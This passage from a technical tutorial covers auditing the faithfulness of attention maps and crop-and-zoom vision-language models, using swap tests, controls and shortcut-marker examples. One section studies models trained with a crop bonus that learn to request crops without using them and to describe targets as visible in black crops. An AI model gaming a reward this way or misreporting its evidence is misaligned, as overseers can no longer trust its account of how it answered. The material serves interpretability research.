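Both studies treat correct focus as a measure of interpretability, but like correct localisation, it can diverge from faithfulness.

The model with class 2 as its default answer shows that an attention map can be faithful even when it focuses on the wrong regions. For a class 2 mosaic, the map gives almost no weight to the planted region, where a person would expect the evidence to be, and that region does have almost no effect on the output. An auditor could still mistake one of the brighter, irrelevant regions for positive evidence for class 2.

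Correct focus can also be misleading. Suppose a model puts 90% of its attention weight on the plane in a mosaic and predicts "plane", but would give the same answer for any mosaic without a car or a bird. Replacing the plane with a frog wouldn't change the output, yet the original mosaic would count as a success in both studies.

Mosaics make it easy to test for this, because swapping one picture for another doesn't leave a hole:

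- Replace the planted plane with a car. The output should change to "car". The result is a normal mosaic, so the model isn't reacting to a strange input.
- Replace an irrelevant picture with another irrelevant one. The output should stay the same.
- Replace the plane with an irrelevant picture. The model should become unsure, and if it still answers "plane", it is using a default answer. This input is less ordinary, because every training mosaic contained a planted region.

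The scores in both studies come from attention weights and predictions on unaltered mosaics, so they can't distinguish these cases. The scores are still useful for comparing training methods, because an accurate model that persistently focuses on irrelevant regions is likely to mislead anyone who reads its attention maps.

### Agreement with human gaze

For ordinary photographs, researchers sometimes use human eye movements instead of a planted region. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared heat maps from several kinds of vision model with eye-tracking data for birds, chest X-rays and faces. They treat gaze as ground truth and call agreement with it fidelity, but such agreement is only evidence of plausibility. If an X-ray model relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the image, a faithful map would agree poorly with a radiologist's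 gaze.

Even the amount of agreement depends on the measure. For Mamba, an alternative to transformers, Stefani and colleagues found that the maps covered almost the same areas as the gaze data but had almost no linear correlation with it. People also tend to look at the centre of a picture, and *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) reports that a model that always attends to the centre scores well on common measures of similarity to human gaze.

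*EVA* compares several hard-attention models on both accuracy and gaze. Its own model takes 12 glimpses of a CIFAR-10 image, each with an 8-by-8-pixel crop and a wider 16-by-16 crop around it. It learns where to place them by REINFORCE, with no information about human gaze. The table uses three gaze measures:

- *Path distance* compares the model's sequence of locations with a person's, and lower is better.
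- *Gaze overlap* is higher when the model's glimpses fall where people looked most.
- The *centre-corrected score* combines four measures, subtracts what a model would get by always attending to the centre, and adds up to 0.1 for moving in a similar way to people.

| Model | Accuracy | Path distance | Gaze overlap | Centre-corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent Attention Model, 8-by-8 crop only | 62.3% | 1,177 | 0.23 | −0.041 |
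| Recurrent Attention Model, both crops | 61.6% | 1,174 | 0.38 | −0.016 |
| Saccader | 77.8% | 928 | 0.28 | −0.001 |
| EVA | 79.8% | 856 | 0.48 | 0.064 |
| EVA without its convolutional network | 62.4% | 800 | 0.51 | 0.057 |
| EVA with a pretrained image network | 76.1% | 825 | 0.79 | 0.080 |
| Gazeformer, trained on human gaze | – | 669 | 0.76 | 0.068 |

EVA is 17.5 points more accurate than the single-crop Recurrent Attention Model, and its glimpses are more like human gaze. These improvements seem to have different causes, because without its convolutional network, EVA is only about as accurate as the older model, but its gaze scores stay much the same. So human-like glimpses don't by themselves make a model accurate. The comparison uses a single random seed, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

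The centre-corrected scores don't show that any of these models matches human gaze locations better than a model that always attends to the centre. Similar movement alone can add as much as 0.1 to a score, so it could account for all of even the highest score, 0.080.

### Was EVA's "auditable record" tested?

*EVA* describes a hard-attention model's sequence of glimpses as an "auditable record" of the evidence behind a decision. It tests whether the sequence matters by replacing the model's chosen locations with others and measuring accuracy again.

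| Glimpse locations | Recurrent Attention Model | EVA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by the model | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Chosen by the model, in random order | 61.3% | 71.3% |
| Random | 43.5% | 70.5% |
| Always the centre | 45.1% | 57.6% |
| Always one corner | 12.8% | 19.6% |

This intervention shows that glimpse locations affect accuracy. But random locations lowered EVA's accuracy by only 9.3 points, compared with 18.1 for the Recurrent Attention Model. EVA's glimpses were more human-like, yet its accuracy depended less on the locations it selected. One likely reason is that its glimpses cover so much of the image. Twelve 8-by-8 crops can include up to 75% of a 32-by-32 image, and the wider crops can cover all of it.

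Changing the order of EVA's glimpses reduces its accuracy almost as much as choosing their locations at random. *EVA* takes this as a sign that the sequence is a meaningful strategy. The drop may also occur because the network performs poorly on sequences unlike those in its training, a problem that also affects tests that remove regions.

The intervention doesn't test whether the record explains a particular prediction, because it changes where the glimpses fall and reports average accuracy over many images. To test that, an auditor would need to keep the recorded locations fixed, change the pixels at one of them in both crops, and check whether the output changes more than it does after a similar change elsewhere. *EVA* proposes replacing some of the model's locations with human ones in future work. That experiment would show whether human locations improve accuracy, but not whether the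 model's own glimpses explain its answer.

An auditor would also need the exact sequence of glimpses from the run being audited, because EVA draws its locations at random and a second run could produce different glimpses and a different answer. In one example, EVA classified the same image as "airplane" in one run and "dog" in another.

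## Checking vision-language models trained to crop and zoom

EVA's glimpses are small crops of a 32-by-32-pixel image, and its output is one of ten classes. Vision-language models answer open-ended questions about much larger photographs, charts and documents, and some can crop and enlarge parts of the image before answering. OpenAI popularised this approach in 2025 with its o3 model, calling it "thinking with images". The crops look like a record of the evidence behind the answer when they are drawn as boxes over the image.

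### One question, step by step

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, describe an open model of this kind, which they built on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One of their examples concerns the colour of an awning in a photograph:

1. The model receives the question, the whole photograph and instructions for using a zoom tool.
2. It writes some reasoning. In this case, it guessed that the awning was green.
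3. It writes a request with four numbers, which give two opposite corners of a box.
4. An ordinary program cuts out the box and adds the crop to the model's context, which is everything the model can read as it continues.
5. The model writes more reasoning, then either requests another crop or answers. During training, it could request crops up to six times.

The second crop missed the awning and showed something blue, and the model changed its correct guess to a wrong answer. So a crop can affect the output. But the model had already guessed the right colour from the whole photograph, before it received any crop.

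Crops are most useful for small details, because models limit the number of tokens they use for an image. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at 10,240 tokens for the whole image and 2,048 for each crop. A sign that fills a thousandth of the photograph gets about 10 tokens in the whole image, but it could get hundreds in a close crop.

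### What the training rewards

DeepEyes learns from questions and correct answers, without examples of good reasoning. Each attempt can earn a reward for a correct answer, a reward for following the required format, and, if the answer is correct, a bonus for requesting at least one crop. No part of the reward depends on where the crop is.

The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, like REINFORCE, makes choices more likely when they earn more than a baseline. The model attempts each question several times, 16 in the case of DeepEyes, and the baseline is the average reward of those attempts. The size of the update for attempt i is

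Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The same value applies to every token that the model wrote in that attempt, including the coordinates of the box.

The table shows two questions with four attempts each, assuming a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.5. The hard question requires a close look at one region, while the easy one can be answered without a crop.

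| Attempt | Reward, hard question | Update, hard question | Reward, easy question | Update, easy question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crops the relevant region | 1.5 | +1.73 | 1.5 | +1.00 |
| Crops an irrelevant region | 0 | −0.58 | 1.5 | +1.00 |
| Answers without a crop | 0 | −0.58 | 1.0 | −1.00 |
| Answers without a crop | 0 | −0.58 | 1.0 | −1.00 |

Training favours the relevant crop on the hard question but any crop on the easy one. A smaller bonus wouldn't solve this, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. With a bonus of 0.1, the updates for the easy question would still be +1 and −1.

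Zheng and colleagues removed questions that the original model always got right. They also removed visual search questions that it could not solve when given the correct region. But they did this before training, and a question can become easy as the model improves.

The bonus is needed because the model otherwise stops cropping. Accuracy on HR-Bench 8K, a set of questions about very large images, was 55.4% without the bonus and 72.6% with it. Zheng and colleagues also trained a version on the same data that reasoned only in text. On V*, a benchmark about small objects in high-resolution photographs, the original model scored 71.2%, the text-only version 88.5%, and DeepEyes 90.1%. Most of the improvement on V* therefore didn't require crops. Training with crops made a large difference on HR-Bench 8K, where the text-only version scored only 60.8%.

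Pixel Reasoner, by Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, starts from the same base model but first learns from 7,500 worked examples. Su and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning then taught it to avoid visual operations such as zooming. It was bad at them to begin with, and many questions didn't need them. They added a "curiosity" bonus for attempts that use a visual operation:

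bonus = α × max(H − share of attempts that use a visual operation, 0)

If the target share H is 0.3 and only one attempt in eight zooms in, that attempt gets a bonus of α × 0.175. The bonus falls to zero once the share reaches the target, and a separate penalty discourages too many operations in one attempt. Unlike the DeepEyes bonus, this one doesn't require a correct answer.

When Su and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the worked examples, it sometimes requested the wrong region, did not use the result and still gave the correct answer. This is the problem that matters most for an audit. They switched to a fixed template to keep such examples out of the training data.

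### Why a crop list is weaker evidence than a glimpse sequence

With the 8-by-8-pixel version of the Recurrent Attention Model, an auditor could be certain that pixels outside the glimpses never reached the output. A list of crops doesn't rule out influence from the rest of the image, because the whole image remains in the context while the model writes its answer. The context also includes the model's reasoning, which may contain the answer before the first crop arrives. The model also chooses each crop after processing the whole image, so it can compute an answer first and then request a crop that fits it.

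This rules out any claim that the model used only the crop. An auditor can still check whether the crop changed the answer, and whether it helped or hurt. *LookWise* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered "speeding" when asked what a street sign prohibited, but answered "slow down" after it also received a crop showing the words "SLOW DOWN!". In another example, the crop made no difference.

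### Swapping the crops

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested this on DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. They replaced each crop with one from elsewhere in the image that overlapped the original by less than about 10%, and kept the written reasoning the same. In separate tests, they replaced the crops with random noise, or kept the crops and inserted a mistake into the reasoning. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, only for questions where the model had used a crop.

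| Model | Change | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | Crop from the wrong place | −1.05 | −0.75 | +0.12 |
| DeepEyes | Noise instead of the crop | −0.52 | −0.63 | +0.50 |
| DeepEyes | Mistake in the reasoning | −13.09 | −13.25 | −9.00 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Crop from the wrong place | −1.64 | −0.14 | −0.55 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Noise instead of the crop | +0.55 | +0.14 | −0.69 |
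| Pixel Reasoner | Mistake in the reasoning | −8.20 | −4.51 | −3.16 |

None of the accuracy changes from altering the crops was statistically significant, while all of those from altering the text were.

Accuracy can hide changes that cancel out, but the number of these changes on V* can be calculated from the p-values. With crops from the wrong place, four of DeepEyes' 191 answers went from right to wrong and two went from wrong to right. Of Pixel Reasoner's 183 answers, four went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right. So the swap changed whether the answer was correct on only about 3% of questions. These counts leave out switches from one wrong answer to another.

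The comparison with text is not entirely fair, because each inserted mistake stated one of the wrong options as a fact, whereas a crop from the wrong place usually just lacks the evidence. Any description of the original crop also stays in the context, since the reasoning is kept fixed. The small effect of the swap may therefore understate how much the crop mattered when the model first received it.

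Zhao and colleagues avoided this by deleting everything after the first crop request, supplying their own crop and letting the model continue. They used questions from V* and had another model judge whether the next response described the target object as visible. They also tested CodeV, a similar model whose training rewards it for zooming into the correct region. The table gives the share of responses that described the target as visible.

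| Model | Crop of the target | Random crop without the target | Grey image | Black image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 98.4% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 97.7% | 56.9% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 12.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

An accurate model would score close to 100% in the first column and 0% in the others. DeepEyes described the target as visible almost every time, even when the crop was completely black, while CodeV almost always described it as absent. Readers can therefore learn very little about the crop from either model's response.

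When the crop is black, the model's statement that the target is visible could still be true of the whole photograph, but anyone reading the transcript would take it to describe the crop. The test also covers only the first response after the crop, and Zhao and colleagues note that it doesn't measure the effect on the final answer.

Their comparison of accuracy with and without the zoom tool comes closer to that. DeepEyes used the tool on nearly every question, but scored 81.8% on V* with it and 83.8% without it. On HR-Bench 8K, the tool raised its accuracy only from 69.5% to 70.9%. The largest gain for any of the three models on any benchmark was 2.9 points, for CodeV on V*. So although DeepEyes did much better on HR-Bench 8K than a text-only version, that earlier result doesn't show that the finished model needs its crops. Training with crops may have improved how it reads the whole image.

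Zhao and colleagues also repeated the training of DeepEyes to see when this behaviour develops. Over 80 steps, its accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, and the share of target-free crops in which it described the target as visible rose from 51.7% to 100%. We would expect this from the easy question in the GRPO example, because as more questions become answerable from the whole image, the model can earn the bonus without reading the crop. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

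### A benchmark where the crops matter

*VisualNeedle* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about crowded, detailed scenes. The models requested crops as usual, but the tool returned altered images. The results for the two models were very different.

| What the tool returned | Accuracy, GPT-5.4 | Accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The requested crop | 31.22% | 56.00% |
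| A random crop | 23.67% | 25.67% |
| The crop as a coarse mosaic | 12.67% | 17.33% |
| The crop, blurred | 11.33% | 14.00% |
| A black image | 8.33% | 12.00% |

Both models clearly relied on fine detail in the crops. Gemini also relied heavily on seeing the region it had selected, since its accuracy fell by 30 points with random crops, while GPT-5.4's fell by less than 8. Both models were still more accurate with random crops than without tools, perhaps because some of those crops included the relevant detail by chance.

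These models are more capable than DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, and the questions are harder to answer from the whole image, so either difference could explain the contrast. It would be a mistake to conclude that the listed crops never affect the answer, or that a model that relies on its crops in one benchmark relies on them for every question.

It therefore helps to sort questions by whether they need a crop. Under the annotation rules in *R^2* (2026), a crop is necessary only if a relevant detail was hard to make out before the crop and is distinguishable after it. Neither requesting a crop of the right region nor answering correctly is enough by itself. An auditor could apply the same rules before testing and report results for necessary and redundant crops separately.

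### Rewarding better crops

Several groups have tried to make the crops more trustworthy through training. *DeFacto* (2025) uses counterfactual examples to discourage correct answers that follow from the wrong evidence, which it calls "spurious correctness". Liu and colleagues instead reward crops that contain enough information to answer the question. During training, a larger vision-language model receives only the crops and tries to answer. If it succeeds, the attempt earns

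0.5 × (average number of crop tokens in the group) / (number of crop tokens in this attempt)

with the ratio capped at 2. If the average is 600 tokens, a sufficient crop of 300 tokens earns 1.0 and one of 1,200 tokens earns 0.25. An insufficient crop earns nothing, however small it is. The size term turned out to be essential. Without it, the model learned to request the entire image, about twice per question.

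GPT-4o then judged the crops sufficient to answer the V* questions in 75.9% of cases, compared with 59.4% for DeepEyes and 41.0% for Pixel Reasoner. When Liu and colleagues trained a model from the same starting point with the curiosity bonus, its crops were sufficient in only 7.9% of cases. Rewarding the use of crops without checking their content can therefore make them much worse as evidence.

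Unlike the earlier sufficiency score, this measure doesn't involve running the audited model on the crops. If GPT-4o can find the correct answer in a crop, the audited model could have used that crop. To test whether it did, Liu and colleagues repeated their swaps. On V*, seven of the new model's 191 answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right. This loss of accuracy is statistically significant, but seven changes is barely more than the six for DeepEyes. On HR-Bench 4K and 8K, the overall effects were small and not significant. The reward made the crops much better but, at most, modestly increased how much the answers depended on them.

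CodeV's remedy is to reward crops of the correct region during training, but in an outside test by Zhao and colleagues, the model described the target as absent in 87.9% of the crops that showed it. In one example, it zoomed into the right area, wrote that the target wasn't there, and gave the correct answer after more zooming. An auditor who checked only the box positions would have missed this error.

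Zhao and colleagues train their model, FaithTwI, on questions that its current version answers more accurately when it receives the correct crop along with the whole image. They repeat this check throughout training and drop questions that have become easy. Only 22.6% of the candidate questions passed, even though the researchers had designed them to require zooming. The model also receives an extra reward for answering without the tool when it can do so reliably. In some training images, the researchers hide the evidence, so the correct response is to say that the question can't be answered.

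FaithTwI described the target as visible in 91.3% of crops that showed it and 2.2% of random crops that didn't. The tool raised its HR-Bench 8K score from 71.5% to 77.3%, a larger gain than for any of the three earlier models.

The choice of questions may not be the main reason for the better descriptions. Without the selection and the extra reward, the model still correctly identified whether the target was present in 91.9% of crops, compared with 94.5% for the full method. Without the 1,000 worked examples it first learned from, the figure fell to 51.9%. In those examples, the model describes each crop and states whether the target is visible, which is what the test measures. The high score therefore shows that FaithTwI describes crops accurately, but is weaker evidence that the model's answers depend on them. The gain from using the tool is better evidence of that, though only on average.

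The results for FaithTwI, like those for the sufficiency reward, come from the researchers who developed the method.

### An experiment that separates the crop from the photograph

Few published experiments have intervened on crops so far, and the most detailed cover small models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They also change the crop but leave the whole image unchanged. If the answer stays the same, the model may have read it from the whole image, relied on its earlier reasoning or guessed.

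An auditor could distinguish these by editing the crop and the photograph independently. For the awning, the auditor needs a second copy of the photograph with the awning changed from green to blue. The auditor replays the episode up to the first crop request, supplies one of the combinations below, and lets the model continue.

| Awning in the photograph | Awning in the crop | Answer if the model relies on the crop | Answer if it relies on the photograph |
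| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Green | Green | Green |
| Green | Blue | Blue | Green |
| Blue | Green | Green | Blue |
| Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |

The two middle rows are the informative ones. If the model answers "green" in all four cases, it is probably relying on its earlier reasoning or on a guess about awnings. The auditor should therefore also run a version in which the reasoning before the crop doesn't mention a colour. Any later crops must come from the same copy as the first, or the model could zoom in again and recover the original colour.

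Models that sample their responses can change their answers for reasons unrelated to the edit, so each combination needs several runs. Editing an irrelevant object in the same way shows how often the editing itself changes the answer. The result to report is the share of runs in which the answer matches the crop, because accuracy has no clear meaning when the two images show different things.

A model may rely on the full photograph when the awning is large and on the crop when it is tiny. The list of crops is then useful evidence only for questions about small details, even if every box is in the right place.

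## Carrying out and reporting an audit

The awning experiment starts from a narrow claim, that the answer came from the crop and not from the whole photograph, and its results can count for or against that claim. An audit of any attention map can follow the same order:

1. State the claim that the map has to support.
2. Establish what access the auditor has to the model.
3. Trace the paths by which information can reach the output.
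4. Choose tests that could prove the claim wrong.
5. Set thresholds before looking at any results.
6. Run the tests along with their controls.
7. Report the result in words no stronger than the tests justify.

"The model looks at the lungs" is too vague to test. A better claim would specify the output, the inputs and the alternative to rule out. An example is "On X-rays from hospitals A and B, the classifier's pneumonia decisions depend on the lungs and not on the hospital marker." This claim needs two tests, one for whether the lungs influence the decisions and one for whether the marker does.

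Setting thresholds early prevents the auditor from choosing whichever test came out well. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) wrote down their hypotheses in advance for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They tested whether measuring how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest helped to identify wrong decisions. For one of their two classifiers, concentrated maps tended to accompany correct positive findings at two hospitals in Hanoi (0.618 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but not at the hospital that supplied the training data (0.484). An auditor who looked only at the Hanoi results could have reported a success. But in the planned test, which used data from the training hospital to combine the maps with the model's confidence, the maps made error detection in Hanoi slightly worse.

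### What each level of access permits

People usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they don't agree on what these terms mean. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count some internal activations and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of tool calls, but not the model's internals. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "grey-box" whether an auditor could fine-tune the model or read its attention weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt shared definitions. Until they do, an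 audit report should list exactly what the auditor could read, change and run.

For attention maps, three levels matter. Each row of the table includes the access in the rows above it.

| The auditor can | Tests this permits | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submit inputs and read outputs | Replace or swap regions, keep only the highlighted regions, try several fills, compare with random regions | Whether the supplied map shows the weights the model actually used |
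| Read and change attention weights and other internals | Move weights or set them to zero, compare attention with gradients, hold a hard selection fixed and replace the rest with noise | Whether the model needed to learn its weights, and whether another training run would give similar maps |
| Retrain the model | Use equal weights, other random seeds or partly masked training images | How the model behaves on kinds of input that the audit didn't include |

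The most important test changes a region and checks whether the decision changes. For this, the auditor needs the model's outputs and a copy of the map to know which regions to edit, but not the model's parameters. The independent predictor for hard attention is a new model, so training it requires suitable images, labels and the audited model's selections, but no permission to retrain the audited model.

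Tracing paths usually requires the source code or a detailed description of the architecture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes access to source code and training data as "outside-the-box" access, separate from access to the model, and reports that outside parties currently get very little of it. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have only a system's outputs, while internal teams may have everything. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes an intermediate option, "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any process on the model without copying its parameters. This would be enough for every test in the middle row.

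Time also limits what an audit can test. Charnock and colleagues note that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, yet external evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. A week may be enough to test edited images, but probably not to retrain a large model with several seeds.

### A constructed example with 400 chest X-rays

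The classifier in this example and all its numbers are invented, but the problem is real. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia model that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

A supplier offers a pneumonia classifier with soft attention. Its attention map, averaged over 400 test X-rays, puts 70% of the weight on the lungs and 4% on the marker that the hospital's equipment stamps in the corner. The supplier presents this as evidence that the classifier relies on the lungs, not the marker. The auditor can submit edited X-rays and see the classifier's decisions.

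Before running any tests, the auditor sets these rules, based on 95% intervals:

- The results support the claim if replacing the top lung region changes more than 20% of decisions and replacing the marker changes fewer than 5%, with each whole interval on the right side of its limit.
- They contradict the claim if the marker's whole interval is above 10%, while replacing a random region and swapping in another marker from the same hospital each change fewer than 5% of decisions.
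- Anything else is inconclusive.

These limits depend on how much reliance on a marker the hospital can tolerate, so the auditor should agree on them with the people who will use the report. They also determine how many images the audit needs. With 400 X-rays, the marker passes the 5% limit only if replacing it changes at most 13 decisions.

The auditor then replaces each region with a realistic continuation of its surroundings and runs three controls.

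| Edit | Decisions changed | Share of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the top lung region | 24 | 6.0% ± 2.3 points |
| Replace the marker | 164 | 41.0% ± 4.8 |
| Control: replace a random region of the same size and similar contrast | 10 | 2.5% ± 1.5 |
| Control: swap in a marker from another X-ray at the same hospital | 8 | 2.0% ± 1.4 |
| Control: swap in a marker from a different hospital | 148 | 37.0% ± 4.7 |

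The map fails because editing the marker, which has 4% of the weight, changes the decision on 35 percentage points more of the images than editing the brightest region in the lungs. The margin of error is at most 5.8 points, however many images changed under both edits. Anyone who read the map as a ranking of influence would have dismissed the marker.

The result for the lungs is less conclusive. Signs of pneumonia may appear in several places, so the classifier may still detect them in one part of the lungs after the auditor removes them from another. To find out whether the classifier relies on the lungs at all, the auditor would have to replace all of both lungs. The finding about the marker doesn't depend on the result of that test.

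### Could the edits themselves have caused the changes?

Masking can change a decision even when it removes nothing relevant. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant areas, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

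The choice of fill also affects the result. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied an attention head that focused on text in the top-left corner of many chest X-rays. When they covered the text with flat grey, the head's attention to the corner increased because the grey patch stood out. When they filled the corner with realistic texture instead, attention to it fell in 79% of images. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) warns that it is unclear which replacement values are neutral in medical images, so using one realistic fill is not enough.

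Each control in the example rules out a different artefact:

- *A random region.* Random replacements change only 2.5% of decisions, so the classifier isn't reacting to just any edit of this size. The random regions need similar contrast, because filling in a plain black corner would barely alter the image.
- *A marker from the same hospital.* This leaves the hospital's identity unchanged but adds any visible seams from the editing. It changes only 2.0% of decisions, so the seams aren't the cause.
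- Swapping in a *different hospital's marker* leaves no gap where a marker should be. It still changes 37.0% of decisions, so the classifier is responding to which marker it receives and not just to a missing one.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran a similar experiment on real models. They swapped the left/right markers between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. Adding a marker more common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

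An auditor can also measure whether a fill favours one class. Sridhar and colleagues use KL divergence to compare how often the model predicts each class on clean images and on images with random areas masked. The divergence is zero when the frequencies match. If a classifier labels half of the clean images healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. The divergence can miss errors that cancel out. If 40 predictions change from healthy to pneumonia and 40 change from pneumonia to healthy, the frequencies stay the same, so the auditor should also count changed decisions.

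Sridhar and colleagues reduce the skew by training a small linear correction on the model's logits, without changing the model. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it requires logits, which some suppliers don't provide. The resulting explanation is also of the corrected model, so an audit of the deployed model should report the uncorrected results too.

### How 4% of the attention can change 41% of the decisions

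The marker may have a small weight but a very large score. If its score is 60, it contributes 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 to the logit, while lungs with an average score of −1 contribute 0.70 × −1 = −0.7. Alternatively, the image network may have copied information about the marker into the lung regions' features before attention weighted them, or the information may have bypassed attention.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can narrow this down by setting the marker's attention weight to zero and leaving the pixels unchanged. If about 41% of decisions change again, most of the influence probably passes through the marker's own weight. If hardly any decisions change, the information reaches the output by another path, and displaying the weights better won't fix the map.

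### The same classifier with hard attention

Suppose the supplier replaces the soft attention with a selector that reads the whole X-ray and picks one crop. A predictor then makes the decision, supposedly from that crop alone. On 400 X-rays, half of which show pneumonia, it is right 91% of the time. The auditor trains a separate predictor on random crops and gives it the same selected crops, and it is right only 62% of the time. These numbers are also invented. The margin of error is less than five points for either figure, so chance can't explain the 29-point gap, but there are at least three other explanations:

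- The choice of crop encodes the decision. For example, the selector may pick the left lung for pneumonia and the right lung for healthy patients.
- Training on random crops was poor preparation. Many of them show only shoulders or background, so the separate predictor had little practice with the kind of crop that the selector prefers.
- The model's own predictor receives something besides the crop, such as a low-resolution view of the whole X-ray.

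To distinguish encoding from poor preparation, the auditor can replace the selected crop with the crop from the same location in an X-ray with the opposite diagnosis. A radiologist should first confirm that the difference is visible within the crop. If the model's own predictor usually changes its decision, it is using the signs of disease. If it usually doesn't, the decision depends on the chosen location or on something outside the crop. Using the same location matters because a replacement crop chosen by the selector could carry the code with it.

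Two further checks help confirm the explanation. In one, the auditor keeps the crop and replaces the predictor's other inputs with noise. In the other, the auditor retrains the separate predictor, pairing each training image with the location that the selector chose for a different image. These locations are still realistic, but they no longer reveal the label.

| Explanation | Opposite evidence at the same location | Noise outside the crop | Separate predictor after retraining |
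| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice encodes the decision | Decision usually stays | No change | Still near 62% |
| Poor preparation | Decision usually changes | No change | Closer to 91% |
| Another input | Decision usually stays | Decision often changes | Still near 62% |

Real results may be mixed, because a model can encode some decisions and read the evidence for others.

Even if the predictor passes, the hospital marker could affect which crop the selector picks, and an audit that always keeps the crop fixed would miss this. The auditor should therefore also replace the marker in the full X-ray, run the selector again and record how often the crop and the decision change.

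### Attention followed by masking in a driving model

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, applied a two-stage procedure to a network they trained to predict steering from a front-facing camera. Soft attention highlighted parts of the road scene, and the second stage removed highlighted areas that had no effect on the prediction.

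The network divides each frame into 200 regions and multiplies each region's features by its attention weight. It then concatenates the results instead of adding them, which Kim and Canny found more accurate. This makes the weights harder to interpret, because the next layer can have separate parameters for each location and so can amplify a region that usually gets little weight. The starting state also uses the average of all the regions, as in Xu and colleagues' captioner.

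Adding attention made little difference to accuracy. The table gives the average steering error in degrees on test data, with the range over three settings of a penalty that spreads attention out.

| Dataset | Convolutional network without attention | Recurrent network without attention | With attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comma.ai | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.44–2.56 |
| HCE | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.18–1.25 |
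| Udacity | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.15–4.19 |

For the masking stage, Kim and Canny scattered 500 random points over the image, with more where attention was high. A clustering algorithm grouped nearby points into "blobs" and discarded isolated ones. Kim and Canny then blacked out the pixels in each blob, ran the network again and kept the blob only if masking it made the steering prediction worse.

By this test, 62% of the blobs that the attention map highlighted on Comma.ai and 58% on HCE were spurious, meaning that masking each one separately had no meaningful effect. This is a good reason to treat a soft map as a list of candidates for testing.

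The percentages are less certain. Kim and Canny give no numerical cut-off for what counts as an effect and no comparison with random areas, and masking with black patches can cause artefacts. Masking one blob at a time can also make two useful cues look spurious if either is enough on its own. Kim and Canny measured the loss of accuracy, so a blob that changed the steering without making it less accurate would not count as causal.

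The procedure can also miss influential areas that receive little attention. An area with 4% of the weight would get about 20 of the 500 points, perhaps enough to form a blob. An area with 0.2% would get about one point, and the algorithm would probably discard it before the masking stage.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists two later driving papers that Canny co-authored, one on textual explanations and one on models that people can advise. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) removes image tokens one at a time and checks whether the influential ones lie on the object of interest. Because this method doesn't start from the attention map, it could catch an influential region that the map shows as dark. Kang also found that how a model is trained can substantially affect how much it relies on irrelevant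 cues, even when the architecture is the same.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested an attention head instead of an image region. In their main set of 200 X-rays, the head focused on the corner in 62% of images, but removing the head from a pneumonia and heart disease classifier changed only 5.0% of the labels. The rate was about the same whether the head focused on the corner (4.9%) or not (5.2%). Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. Another possibility is that this classifier's diagnoses don't depend on the text. Editing the text and comparing the diagnoses would help decide between these explanations, because it removes the information from every head at once.

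### Wording the findings

The report should state the claim tested, the model version, the auditor's access to the model, the paths traced, the edits made, the thresholds and when the auditor set them, and every result, including those of the controls. The conclusion should refer to that claim and not call the attention map "faithful" or "unfaithful" in general.

*If the results support the map.* These numbers are for an imaginary classifier that passes:

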